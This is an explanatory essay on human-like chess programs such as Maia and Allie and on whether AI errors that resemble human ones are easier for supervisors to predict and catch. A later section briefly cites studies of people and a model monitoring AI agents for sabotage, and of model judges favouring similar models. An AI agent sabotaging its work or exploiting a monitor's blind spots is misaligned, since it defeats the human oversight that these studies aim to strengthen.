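Lowering the temperature only shifts a model's choices toward moves to which it already gives high probability. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, saw the limits of this method in the original Maia networks' Lichess ratings. At low temperatures, the weakest networks seemed to outplay the people they imitated, but strength rose much less across the networks than across the players they imitated. The network for 1900-rated players was clearly weaker than those players, except in bullet games, which leave almost no time to plan.

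Allie's trials against people show how large the shortfall can become. Zhang and colleagues had four versions of Allie and the original Maia networks play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess, then calculated the rating a human would need to get the same results. For example, a program that scores 75% against a group of players performs 193 points above the group's average rating. The skill calibration errors below are averages over groups of players, each spanning 200 rating points.

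| System | Mean skill calibration error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest in rating | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, temperature 1 | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always the likeliest move, rating set to 2500 | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed amount of search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

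Without search, Allie had a performance rating of 2136 against players rated 2500, even though its rating input matched theirs. Against opponents above 2400, it scored 11%. Randomness in move selection accounts for part of the gap, since always playing the most likely move raised the performance rating to 2260, about a third of the way to 2500. The rest must come from the network's most likely moves, which are apparently worse than the ones 2500-rated players choose.

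Zhang and colleagues report that the versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. One opponent, rated 2038, wrote that one such loss "seemed to come out of nowhere" and was neither a missed tactic nor a sensible sacrifice. A model that imitates strong players without calculating therefore makes errors unlike theirs, and removing those errors would make it both stronger and more faithful to human play.

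Search can supply the missing calculation. Allie uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Leela also uses. At each step, the program follows one line of play from the current position. It chooses every move along the line by maximising

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value over earlier steps, and P is the probability that a person would play it. N is the number of earlier visits to the position, and n is the number of times the program tried this move there. The second term makes the program try likely human moves first, and it shrinks as the program tries a move more often. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the program updates the averages along the line. After the last step, the program favours the moves it explored most.

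Allie's value estimates also come from human games. The network learned to predict how those games end, about as accurately as Stockfish's evaluations do. The fixed version of the search takes 50 steps for every move. The adaptive version takes 50 on average, in proportion to how long it predicts a person would think, so it searches little before an obvious recapture and much more in a position where people hesitate.

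Adaptively redistributing the same amount of search raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated players from 2318 to 2528. Both versions matched 55.9% of human moves, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search. Adaptive search made Allie nearly 400 points stronger against 2500-rated players than it was without search, and slightly more accurate. The gain in accuracy appeared among players rated 2300 and above. Adaptive search made Allie a slightly worse match for 1100-rated players, against whom it was 96 points too strong, compared with 34 without search.

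These figures are estimates. With five systems and eight groups of players, each pairing averaged fewer than 200 games, so any one performance rating could easily be off by 50 points. Errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between 2318 and 2528, but the almost perfect match at 2500 may be partly luck.

The trials also measured results rather than mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the adaptive version's blunders with those of 2500-rated people. Overall move-matching accuracy would hardly reveal a difference in the few moves that decide a game, since it was the same for two versions of Allie that differed by 210 points against the strongest players.

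### Why search had made Maia worse

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even ten steps of search cut Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues traced the loss to settings borrowed from a standard engine. The number c in the formula above determines how strongly the search favours likely human moves. The program plays what the network predicts when c is very large and whatever looks best when c is small. Jacob and colleagues gave the same Maia networks 50 steps of search and varied c, with each network predicting players at its own level.

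| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

In every row, accuracy rises as search gains influence, then falls. A little search helps choose between moves that a person might well play, but too much replaces the network's predictions with moves the person didn't find. Stronger players calculate more and respond to smaller differences between moves, which would explain why the best c is lower and the gain larger for them. For 1100-rated players, the gain was only 0.2 points, barely above the margin of error, while the loss at c = 0.5 was 3.7 points. A developer who tuned the search on strong players and then used it at every rating would remove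 many of weak players' mistakes from the imitation.

The predicted probabilities also improved, after an adjustment to how the program turns its search into probabilities. For 1900-rated players, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the moves people played rose from 23.7% to 24.2%.

Jacob and colleagues also had the searching programs play 1,000 games at each setting against the same network without search, with both sides sampling at a temperature of 1. Most settings improved both the predictions and the results. At some settings, the programs won more than 90% of their games and predicted human moves better than the network alone. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of roughly 380 rating points. For the 1900 network, which had been hundreds of points too weak, much of that gain would bring it closer in strength to the players it imitates. Jacob and colleagues did not check this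 in games against people.

### Choosing how closely to follow people

A developer may still want a system that plays better than the people it imitates but remains recognisably like them. Jacob and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between the expected value of the program's moves and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the program's move probabilities differ from people's. The divergence is the sum of π(a) × log(π(a)/p(a)) over all moves, where π(a) is the probability that the program plays move a and p(a) is the probability that a person does. It is zero when the probabilities are equal, and it grows quickly when the program favours moves that people seldom play.

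The program maximises the expected value minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the price of departing from human play. If each move a has a known value Q(a), the best solution is

π(a) ∝ p(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

The program starts from the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the value of the move, and rescales them to add up to one. A move that people never play keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. If two moves have equal value, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same, so the program still prefers the one people play more often. When λ is very large, the program chooses moves as people do, and when λ is near zero, it always picks the best of the moves people play.

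Suppose the three moves from the earlier example, which humans play 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, give winning chances of 40%, 50% and 55%. The most popular move is then a blunder, because it is 15 percentage points worse than the best one.

| How the program chooses | First move (40% chance of winning) | Second move (50%) | Third move (55%) | Expected chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As people do | 50% | 30% | 20% | 46% |
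| Temperature 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 44% |
| λ = 1 | 47% | 31% | 22% | 46% |
| λ = 0.1 | 23% | 37% | 41% | 50% |
| λ = 0.02 | Under 1% | 11% | 89% | 54% |

With λ = 0.1, the expected chance of winning rises from 46% to 50%, and the frequency of the blunder falls from 50% to 23%. A supervisor who expected the usual human rate would recognise each blunder but expect more than twice as many as occur. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect in this position, because it makes the most popular move more likely regardless of its quality.

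Monte Carlo tree search approximates this kind of compromise. It measures the divergence in the other direction, so the formula doesn't describe its moves exactly, but Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little. Zhang and colleagues explain that λ is proportional to c divided by the square root of the number of search steps, so searching longer with the same c would give human play less weight. Allie's adaptive version raises c along with the number of steps to keep λ constant. A longer search then improves its estimates of the moves' values without reducing the weight on human play.

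The compromise depends on those estimates. If the search overrates a bad move that one human player in twenty would choose, the program may play it most of the time.

Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. They used the version without messages or negotiation. Because ordinary tree search doesn't work with simultaneous moves, they developed a different algorithm with the same kind of penalty. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as a pure imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that imitator.

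With a weak tie to human play (λ = 0.001), the program scored about 5% higher than searches with no such tie and predicted people about 6% better. (Diplomacy scores and chess winning chances are on different scales, so the values of λ aren't comparable.) The tie probably helped because success in Diplomacy depends on what the other players do, and the opponents in these tests had learned from human games. A chess engine has less to gain from a tie to human play because it can become very strong through self-play alone.

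### Using an engine to predict people

Allie's search relies on the same network that predicts human moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) instead uses separate systems to predict human moves and to evaluate them. Maia-3 first proposes the 16 moves it rates most likely, which include the human's actual move more than 99% of the time, and Stockfish scores each one. A small network trained on human games then uses those scores to adjust Maia-3's predictions. This network makes no adjustments before training, so any it makes afterward are learned from how people's choices relate to Stockfish's scores.

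Matilda raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated 3000 and above. The improvement was much smaller for players rated 2800 to 2900 and slight for those rated 2500 to 2800. Below 2500, Carlson gave the network no engine scores, and its predictions were practically the same as Maia-3's.

Extra training games from strong players do not explain the gain. Carlson trained two versions on the same smaller set of games, one with the engine's scores and one without. For players rated above 3000, the version with the scores reduced the average penalty −log p by about 10% compared with Maia-3, while the version without them reduced it by about 0.5%.

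Some of the people being predicted might have used an engine. At least three-quarters of the raw data above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as programs or flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but any undetected cheats would still make an engine seem better at predicting human play than it is. Results from Go make it less likely that cheating explains the whole effect. In Go, the same design improved predictions by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015, before they could study with superhuman programs, and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. It made no difference for amateurs. Strong players apparently calculate some of what the engine calculates, and a model without search misses it.

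Matilda helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 ranked most likely was at least 100 centipawns worse than the engine's best candidate and the human played that best candidate. Adding the engine's scores reduced the penalty by 41% in those positions. But when players rated 2800 and above played something other than the engine's first choice, Matilda predicted their moves 3.8% worse than Maia-3. Although many of these moves were good alternatives, they include nearly all of the players' mistakes, so Matilda may well model elite players' moves better overall but their mistakes worse. Carlson measured only how well Matilda predicts human moves, so its playing strength is unknown.

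A better network design can also improve both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. *Chessformer* uses the same design for two networks: Maia-3, trained on human games, and Leela-CF, trained on games that Leela played against itself. Leela-CF added more than 100 points to the full engine's strength, and Maia-3 set the record for predicting human moves. The paper concludes that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. This is true of the design, but the two results came from separate networks. No shared design can remove the conflict that arises when people prefer a losing move, which Maia-3 should give a high probability and Leela-CF a low one.

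## Can people anticipate a system better when it errs as they do?

How predictable a system is depends on who is predicting it. Stockfish should choose the same move every time it searches the same position to the same fixed depth, so someone who runs a copy can know its next move in advance, while a club player without a copy may be unable to guess it. Even a slightly different copy helps a lot. In tests by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, versions of Stockfish searching 11 and 15 half-moves deep chose the same move in 69% of positions, whereas players rated 1900 chose the deeper version's move only 41% of the time.

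*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model that predicts a language model's choices from a single inferred belief. The statistical model predicted capable language models better than weak ones, whose choices followed the belief only loosely. So language models, too, become easier for this kind of predictor to anticipate as they improve. Human supervisors predict differently, and they usually can't run a copy of the system. A copy of an AI agent would help only if it encountered the same files, websites and people as the original.

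### How well anyone can guess

A faithful imitator of people is random by design. Suppose that players of a certain rating split 55%, 25% and 20% over three moves, and that the imitator plays the moves in those proportions. Even its developer can do no better than guess the first move every time, which is right 55% of the time. A supervisor who plays like that group and predicts the move they would choose themselves is right only when both happen to pick the same move, which is about 41% of the time (0.55² + 0.25² + 0.20²).

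A low sampling temperature would make the program easier to predict, but would also remove its less common mistakes. People are partly unpredictable, so a system that copies them exactly has to be unpredictable too.

However, a supervisor may not need to predict the exact move. If they know the split, they can prepare for all three moves and expect each about as often as it occurs, whereas an engine might play a fourth move that they never considered. Human-like error could help in this way even if the supervisor still couldn't predict most individual mistakes.

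Often the supervisor mainly needs to know whether the system will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety. By that standard, a strong chess engine is highly predictable to a club player, who can be nearly sure that its next move won't be a blunder. Dziwniel and Lu's clock-aware imitator blundered on 11.4% of its moves under severe time pressure, so a supervisor who always expected a sound move in those conditions would be wrong about one time in nine.

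This comparison favors the engine, because in most supervised work even a strong system sometimes fails. It then matters whether its failures follow a pattern that people can learn. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's results depend mainly on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Both are easy to predict from a single fact about the trip, while two of the others have no simple pattern. A passenger could learn to avoid the fog-sensitive system in fog, whether or not human drivers also struggle in it.

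### What agreement rates suggest

If supervisors predict a system by asking what they would do themselves, published agreement rates give a rough idea of how accurate their predictions would be. This is an inference, because the players in those studies were choosing their own moves, not predicting a program's.

At a depth of 15, Stockfish chose the same move as players rated 1100 about 36% of the time and players rated 1900 about 41% of the time. The Maia networks for those groups ranked the player's move as most likely 51% and 53% of the time. A supervisor at either level who predicted that a program would play the move they would choose themselves would therefore be right about Maia more often than about Stockfish, by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points. This advantage probably extends beyond obvious moves such as recaptures. All the programs matched people more often when one move was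 clearly best, but Maia's lead over Leela was about the same whether or not one was.

These figures assume that Maia always plays its most likely move. If an imitator samples its moves instead, the relevant measure is its expected accuracy, which is 43.8% for the better version of Siu and Istead's UniMaia. That result comes from different positions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 36% to 41% for Stockfish, but it suggests that an imitator loses much of its advantage over Stockfish when it makes rarer mistakes as often as people do.

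No published experiment appears to have directly tested this by asking people to predict the moves of both a human-like chess program and an engine. It would be simple to have players of known rating predict moves by the human-like program, a full-strength engine and a weakened engine, without knowing which was which, and say whether they expected a blunder.

An experiment on this question would need careful scoring. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict the next move of a program playing four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares. With so many options, most exact guesses are wrong, and this can hide real differences in how well people understand the program. The researchers therefore give partial credit based on the program's own ratings of the moves. Someone who names its second choice gets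 nearly full credit if the program rated the two moves almost equally. Their studies demonstrated the scoring method but did not compare human-like programs with others.

The instructions given to participants can also affect the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks participants to guess how a "robot" will answer yes-or-no questions, and stresses that they should not give their own opinion. Without such a warning, participants in a chess test might name the move they would play themselves, which would favour the imitator.

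### A robot that is easy to predict without making mistakes

The clearest evidence that design can make a system easier to anticipate comes from robotics. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot to visit several targets in an order that people could predict after watching its first few moves. They assumed that people expect a robot to be roughly efficient, so that someone who has seen the start of a route gives each possible ending a probability proportional to e^(−βc), where c is the length of the remaining route and β measures how strongly the person expects efficiency. The robot chooses the route whose ending is most probable, under this assumption, given its first few moves.

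Suppose β is 1, as in their experiment. After the most efficient first step, of length 1, the three ways to finish have lengths of 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4. An observer would give the shortest one a probability of 40%. After a slightly longer first step of 1.2, the lengths are 6.5, 9.0 and 9.5, and the shortest gets 88%. The second route is 10% longer in total (7.7 instead of 7.0), but an observer is more than twice as likely to guess how it continues.

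Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people. Each participant saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest. One robot always took the shortest route. The other two chose routes meant to make the remaining order clear, one after the first target and the other after the second. People who had seen one target best predicted the robot meant to be clear after one. Those who had seen two predicted both of these robots better than the shortest-route robot. The formula's estimates of how often people would guess correctly correlated with their actual success at 0.87.

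In a second experiment, 14 people steered a small robot that had to reach certain targets before a larger, autonomous robot did. They succeeded more often when the autonomous robot planned its route so that the rest was easy to predict after its first target, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot that planned this way.

The clear planners took longer routes but still visited every target, so their predictability made them less efficient but required no errors. The robot did not learn from human behaviour either, although one online participant said of a clear planner that "he thinks like me". However, the robot that planned for clarity after two targets confused and frustrated some people because its first moves looked odd.

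When people had seen no moves, they predicted the shortest route best. They could roughly work out the efficient order for five or six targets and expected the robot to follow it. In tasks like this, human-like mistakes would presumably make a robot harder to anticipate. The result may not carry over to a chess engine, because a club player cannot work out the best move. The experiments also did not test a robot that made human-like mistakes.

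### Do people know where a system will fail?

People can be bad at predicting individual errors. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict how an image classifier would label pictures, some of which were about baseball. Participants saw three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each picture. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block. Participants without further help tried to spot the errors and averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions. They would have scored 14 in each block by always expecting the classifier to be right.

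In the last two blocks, another group also saw the four pictures closest to the one in question by the classifier's internal measurements. This group averaged 13.9 and then 14.3, barely above the simple rule. The extra pictures also lowered people's own accuracy in recognising baseball, from 98.9% in the first block to about 93%. Predictions might be better in ordinary use, because Glasgow and colleagues had chosen pictures on which the classifier failed more often than usual and the neighbouring pictures were often misleading.

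Schneier and Sanders would expect people to struggle with errors of this kind. Their proposal also requires people to be better at anticipating humanlike errors. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) provides the most direct support for this. In its main survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The survey collected almost 19,000 such judgements.

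In a smaller test, with 585 pairs of questions about school chemistry and logic, some answers came from people and others from language models. Participants knew this but not which answers came from which. When they confidently predicted that the next answer would be right or wrong, they were correct more often if the answer came from a person. The link between their confidence and the answers' accuracy was less clear for language models.

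Since participants did not know who had answered, a general distrust of machines, or faith in them, cannot easily explain the difference. More likely, people's sense of which abilities go together fits human performance better than model performance. In the main survey, for example, people who saw the language model Llama-2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. But the evidence is thin, because only 15 people supplied the human answers, the test covered two subjects, and the language models dated from 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have directly replicated the study, and none of the systems it tested was trained to make human mistakes.

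The main survey also suggests that a better model can be harder to judge. Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to estimate people's expectations, then compared its estimates with how eight language models performed. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last, because its successes had led people to expect too much of it on other questions. The differences were small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

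### Expectations change when people know it is an AI

Supervisors usually know they are supervising a machine, and that may stop them from using what they know about people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the human and AI partners' accuracy topic by topic, so the AI had roughly human strengths and weaknesses.

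Participants who got no feedback expected another person to score 0.8 points higher than themselves on average, and the AI to score 3.0 points higher. Those who learned the actual scores after each set adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. At the end, they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 points higher than an equally strong person, and a weak AI partner about 0.2 points higher than an equally weak person.

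They also expected the AI's abilities in different topics to be more closely correlated than a person's. After the first round with a weak AI partner, they lowered their estimates of its ability in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly found that participants carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next. If an AI's mistakes were human-like in one kind of work but not in another, experience with the first could mislead its supervisor about the second.

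When participants in the no-feedback group thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they expected another person to do badly too. They predicted similar scores for the AI however well they thought they had done. The proposal relies on supervisors reasoning from their own mistakes to the system's, and participants did this much less for the AI, even though its performance by topic resembled a person's. But the resemblance was only in topic scores, so the AI may have missed different questions than people did. Participants might also have reasoned differently if they had known the AI was trained to imitate people. Kelly and colleagues did not test either possibility.

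A later experiment found that people do use their own preferences as a guide when they predict an AI's. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made nine economic decisions, such as how much to bet or how much to give a stranger. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would make on a user's behalf, with a bonus for coming within 10%. For every decision, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to predict choices like their own.

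He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict human choices instead of GPT-4o's. Those predictions were substantially more accurate, although people projected their own preferences about as strongly as before. Experience with AI didn't make people better at predicting GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had chosen as the average person did, the original predictions would have been closer to the truth, which counts in favour of imitation. But most of these problems have no right answer, so the results concern preferences more than mistakes. Participants also predicted an average over many responses, which is easier to anticipate than a single action by a system that chooses partly at random.

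The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because people were judging different things. In the trivia study, they judged an AI's ability and assumed it exceeded their own. In the economic study, they judged what preferences an AI would have when acting for a user, and assumed these would be roughly the same as people's. Predicting mistakes probably involves both kinds of judgement.

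### Why a partial imitation could be worse

He and colleagues describe such predictions with a formula:

predicted AI choice = H + r × (AI's actual choice − H) + ρ × (own choice − H)

H is the average human choice, r is the share of the AI's departure from human behaviour that people anticipate (from 0 to 1), and ρ measures how far they project their own preferences onto the AI. Suppose people give away 30 tokens on average, the AI gives away 50, and the person predicting would give 10. If r = 0.25 and ρ = 0.3, the prediction is 30 + 0.25 × (50 − 30) + 0.3 × (10 − 30) = 29 tokens, 21 fewer than the AI gives.

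When r is below 1, making an AI more human-like can leave its users worse off. Suppose a user loses 1 point on average by deciding without studying the problem, and would lose more by studying it. If the user lets the AI decide, the user loses the square of the AI's distance from the user's ideal choice, but anticipates only half of that distance.

| AI's distance from the ideal choice | Loss the user expects from delegating | What the user does | Actual loss |
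|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | Decides alone | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | Delegates | 3.61 |

The second AI is closer to what the user wants, close enough that the user trusts it more than they should. An imitator that reproduces most human behaviour but still makes some errors that people would not could mislead its supervisor in the same way. This result is theoretical, and He and colleagues did not observe such losses in their experiment, but it suggests that the benefits of human-likeness need not grow steadily as the imitation improves. A supervisor who understood the remaining differences (r = 1) would avoid the problem.

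People can also predict the direction of an effect correctly but misjudge its size. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), users wrote instructions for their own chatbots and predicted what traits the instructions would produce. For empathy, their predictions correlated at 0.68 with a measure taken from the model's internal activity. But several traits were considerably weaker than users expected. A supervisor whose predictions were like this could tell which of two systems was more prone to an error but still plan too many or too few checks.

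### Strange failures that are easy to learn

One typical way AI errors differ from human ones is that the AI fails at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this pattern discourages people from relying on an AI tool. 577 people watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

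Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them $0.50 for each success. Those who bid high enough against a randomly drawn price got to use the tool and paid that price instead of their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. If bidders care only about average winnings, a bid of $0.25 means they expect the attempt to succeed about half the time.

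More failures led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The kind of failure made little difference. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid $0.25, a gap that chance could easily explain. However, there were some signs that failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five failures on easy diagrams also led to lower bids than five on hard ones, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

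Bids measure willingness to pay, which is different from the ability to predict. Someone who knows exactly which diagrams will fail may bid a lot for some and nothing for others, yet have the same average bid as someone who has no idea and bids a middling amount for all of them. Participants did predict whether each of the first ten attempts would succeed, earning $0.10 for every correct guess, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often they were right. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, which may make it possible to find out.

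They explain the small difference by pointing to two separate things that make a system easier to rely on, which are whether its failures match what people already expect and how clearly people can see the pattern. In this experiment, the tool failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Both patterns were simple, so people could learn the strange one about as easily as the familiar one.

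A calculator is their example of a system that is easy to predict without being human-like. It does arithmetic far better than any person and cannot hold a conversation, yet people know what to expect from it and use it readily. Someone multiplying two seven-digit numbers can't foresee the answer but can be confident that the calculator will get it right. Giving it human-like mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, would make it less predictable in the way that matters to its user.

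General-purpose AI systems do too many different things for people to learn their limits as easily. Familiar errors would help most where a system's own pattern of failure is hard to see. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the tool's failures depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. They expect this to reduce reliance more than failures on easy tasks would. A system that faithfully imitated human errors would still have some of this problem, because its mistakes would match people's expectations but also be partly random.

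## Do supervisors catch and correct human-like mistakes more often?

A supervisor who did not predict a mistake may still catch it once it has happened. Familiarity with that kind of mistake could help them know where to look, but it could also make the mistake harder to notice, because one they would have made themselves looks right to them.

Software reviewers may be better at catching the kinds of mistakes that people make. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by human developers with programs by three language models. The models' programs were simpler and more repetitive, but they had more unused code, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The developers' programs had more problems that make code hard to maintain. A reviewer who has learned from colleagues' work to look for tangled structure might find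 little wrong with a model's code and approve a vulnerability. The paper concludes that AI-assisted programming needs specialised checks.

Knowing how other people misbehave also seems to help people spot similar misbehavior by machines. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had people and the language model GPT-5-mini look for sabotage by AI agents. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model did better with sabotage hidden in routine operations. This finding comes from reading the cases where the two disagreed, so it is suggestive at best.

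The case against is that a system and its supervisor can have shared blind spots, which are mistakes that the system makes and the supervisor tends to miss. The club player who would have played 5...Nxd5 has little reason to stop it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word often trips up both people and language models. Both do well on a problem in which some soup gets warmer, but when the problem says only that the soup is on the table, both tend to miss that it gets colder. Someone checking the model's answer could easily approve that mistake.

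### How many mistakes get through

The number of errors that escape a reviewer depends on how many the system makes and how often the reviewer overlooks them:

undetected errors = number of items × system's error rate × reviewer's miss rate

The miss rate is the chance that the reviewer overlooks one of the system's errors. All the figures below are invented. In the first two rows, each system handles 1,000 items and makes 100 errors.

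| Invented case | Errors per 1,000 items | Reviewer's miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien errors | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Human-like errors | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Alien errors that reviewers don't think to look for | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Alien errors from a less accurate system | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Alien errors from a very accurate system | 30 | 100% | 30 |

The human-like system does worse in the first comparison, but measurements of how often each system errs, or of how often reviewers miss those errors, could reverse that result. If both systems err equally often, the human-like system is better whenever reviewers miss a smaller share of its errors. If reviewers miss 60% of human-like errors and 20% of alien ones, the human-like system is still better when the alien system errs more than three times as often.

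The last row matters most for a system that could be much more accurate than its supervisor. Even if the reviewer misses all 30 of its errors, fewer get through than the 60 from the human-like system. The formula also counts all errors equally, but a developer would want to weight them by harm, since one security hole can matter more than fifty poorly chosen variable names.

Yamada, a translation researcher at Kansai University, repeated a 2014 experiment in which college students corrected Google's machine translations, this time with output from Google's newer neural system. The students corrected a smaller share of the errors than in 2014, but their finished translations contained fewer errors because the neural system made fewer to begin with. Neural translations tend to read more like a person's work, which may be why their errors were harder to correct.

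*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether staff recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, with healthcare as its main example. An organisation could plant both human-like mistakes and mistakes unlike a human's in otherwise good work, then count how many of each its own reviewers miss.

### Measuring whether two judges err alike

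Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared blind spots, because two accurate judges agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Error consistency corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share there would be if their errors were unrelated. It is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) for two judges who are each right 90% of the time, and 50% for two who are each right half the time. A k of 0 means that the judges err together no more often than they would by chance, and a k of 1 means that they always err on the same items.

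If a supervisor and a system are each wrong on a share e of the items, the supervisor would have been wrong on a share e + k(1 − e) of the system's errors. With e = 20%, that share is 20% when k = 0 and 60% when k = 0.5. The invented miss rates in the first two rows of the table therefore match a supervisor who is right 80% of the time and overlooks exactly the errors they would have made themselves.

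Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. This exaggerates the danger for a supervisor, who will at least notice that the system's answer differs from their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a measure called CAPA, which keeps the form of the equation above but replaces observed agreement with the average probability that two models would choose the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities.

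Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare the mistakes of 130 language models with those of similarly accurate models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges showed this bias, even after adjusting for the accuracy of the models they judged.

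All of these comparisons are between models. They show that a reviewer can be too lenient with a system that shares its weaknesses, but they don't establish that human reviewers behave the same way. As models become more alike, they could become more or less like people.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compares models with people on 3,957 questions from tasks such as checking facts, detecting deception and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. The majority answer of three human raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, was right 65.3% of the time. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human answer was also wrong 63% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 38%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People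 are therefore a more independent check on a model than another model is, but they still missed most of the questions that Sonnet missed, presumably in part because some questions are hard for everyone.

Language models and people can also choose the same wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When the smallest model erred, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a set of reasoning tasks, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models made similar kinds of errors to people, although the order of the tasks affected models less, and less consistently, than people. These models share many human errors even though their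 developers did not try to copy them, so their supervisors already have to deal with some shared blind spots.

### What happens when an adviser errs as people do

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) directly tested the effect of similarity by giving people equally accurate decision aids that made different errors. One kind erred where people tend to err, another erred at random, and a third erred where people tend to be right.

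When an aid disagreed with them, people were more likely to take its advice if its errors were human-like. They also considered the human-like aids more accurate, useful and predictable, although all the aids were equally accurate. The experiments gave no evidence that similarity helped people tell good advice from bad. People's final decisions were slightly more accurate with the aids whose errors differed from their own.

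Because people are more willing to take a human-like aid's advice, they may give up a correct answer when that advice is wrong. Such an aid is also wrong mainly on questions that mislead most people, so even those who start with the right answer may be unsure of it.

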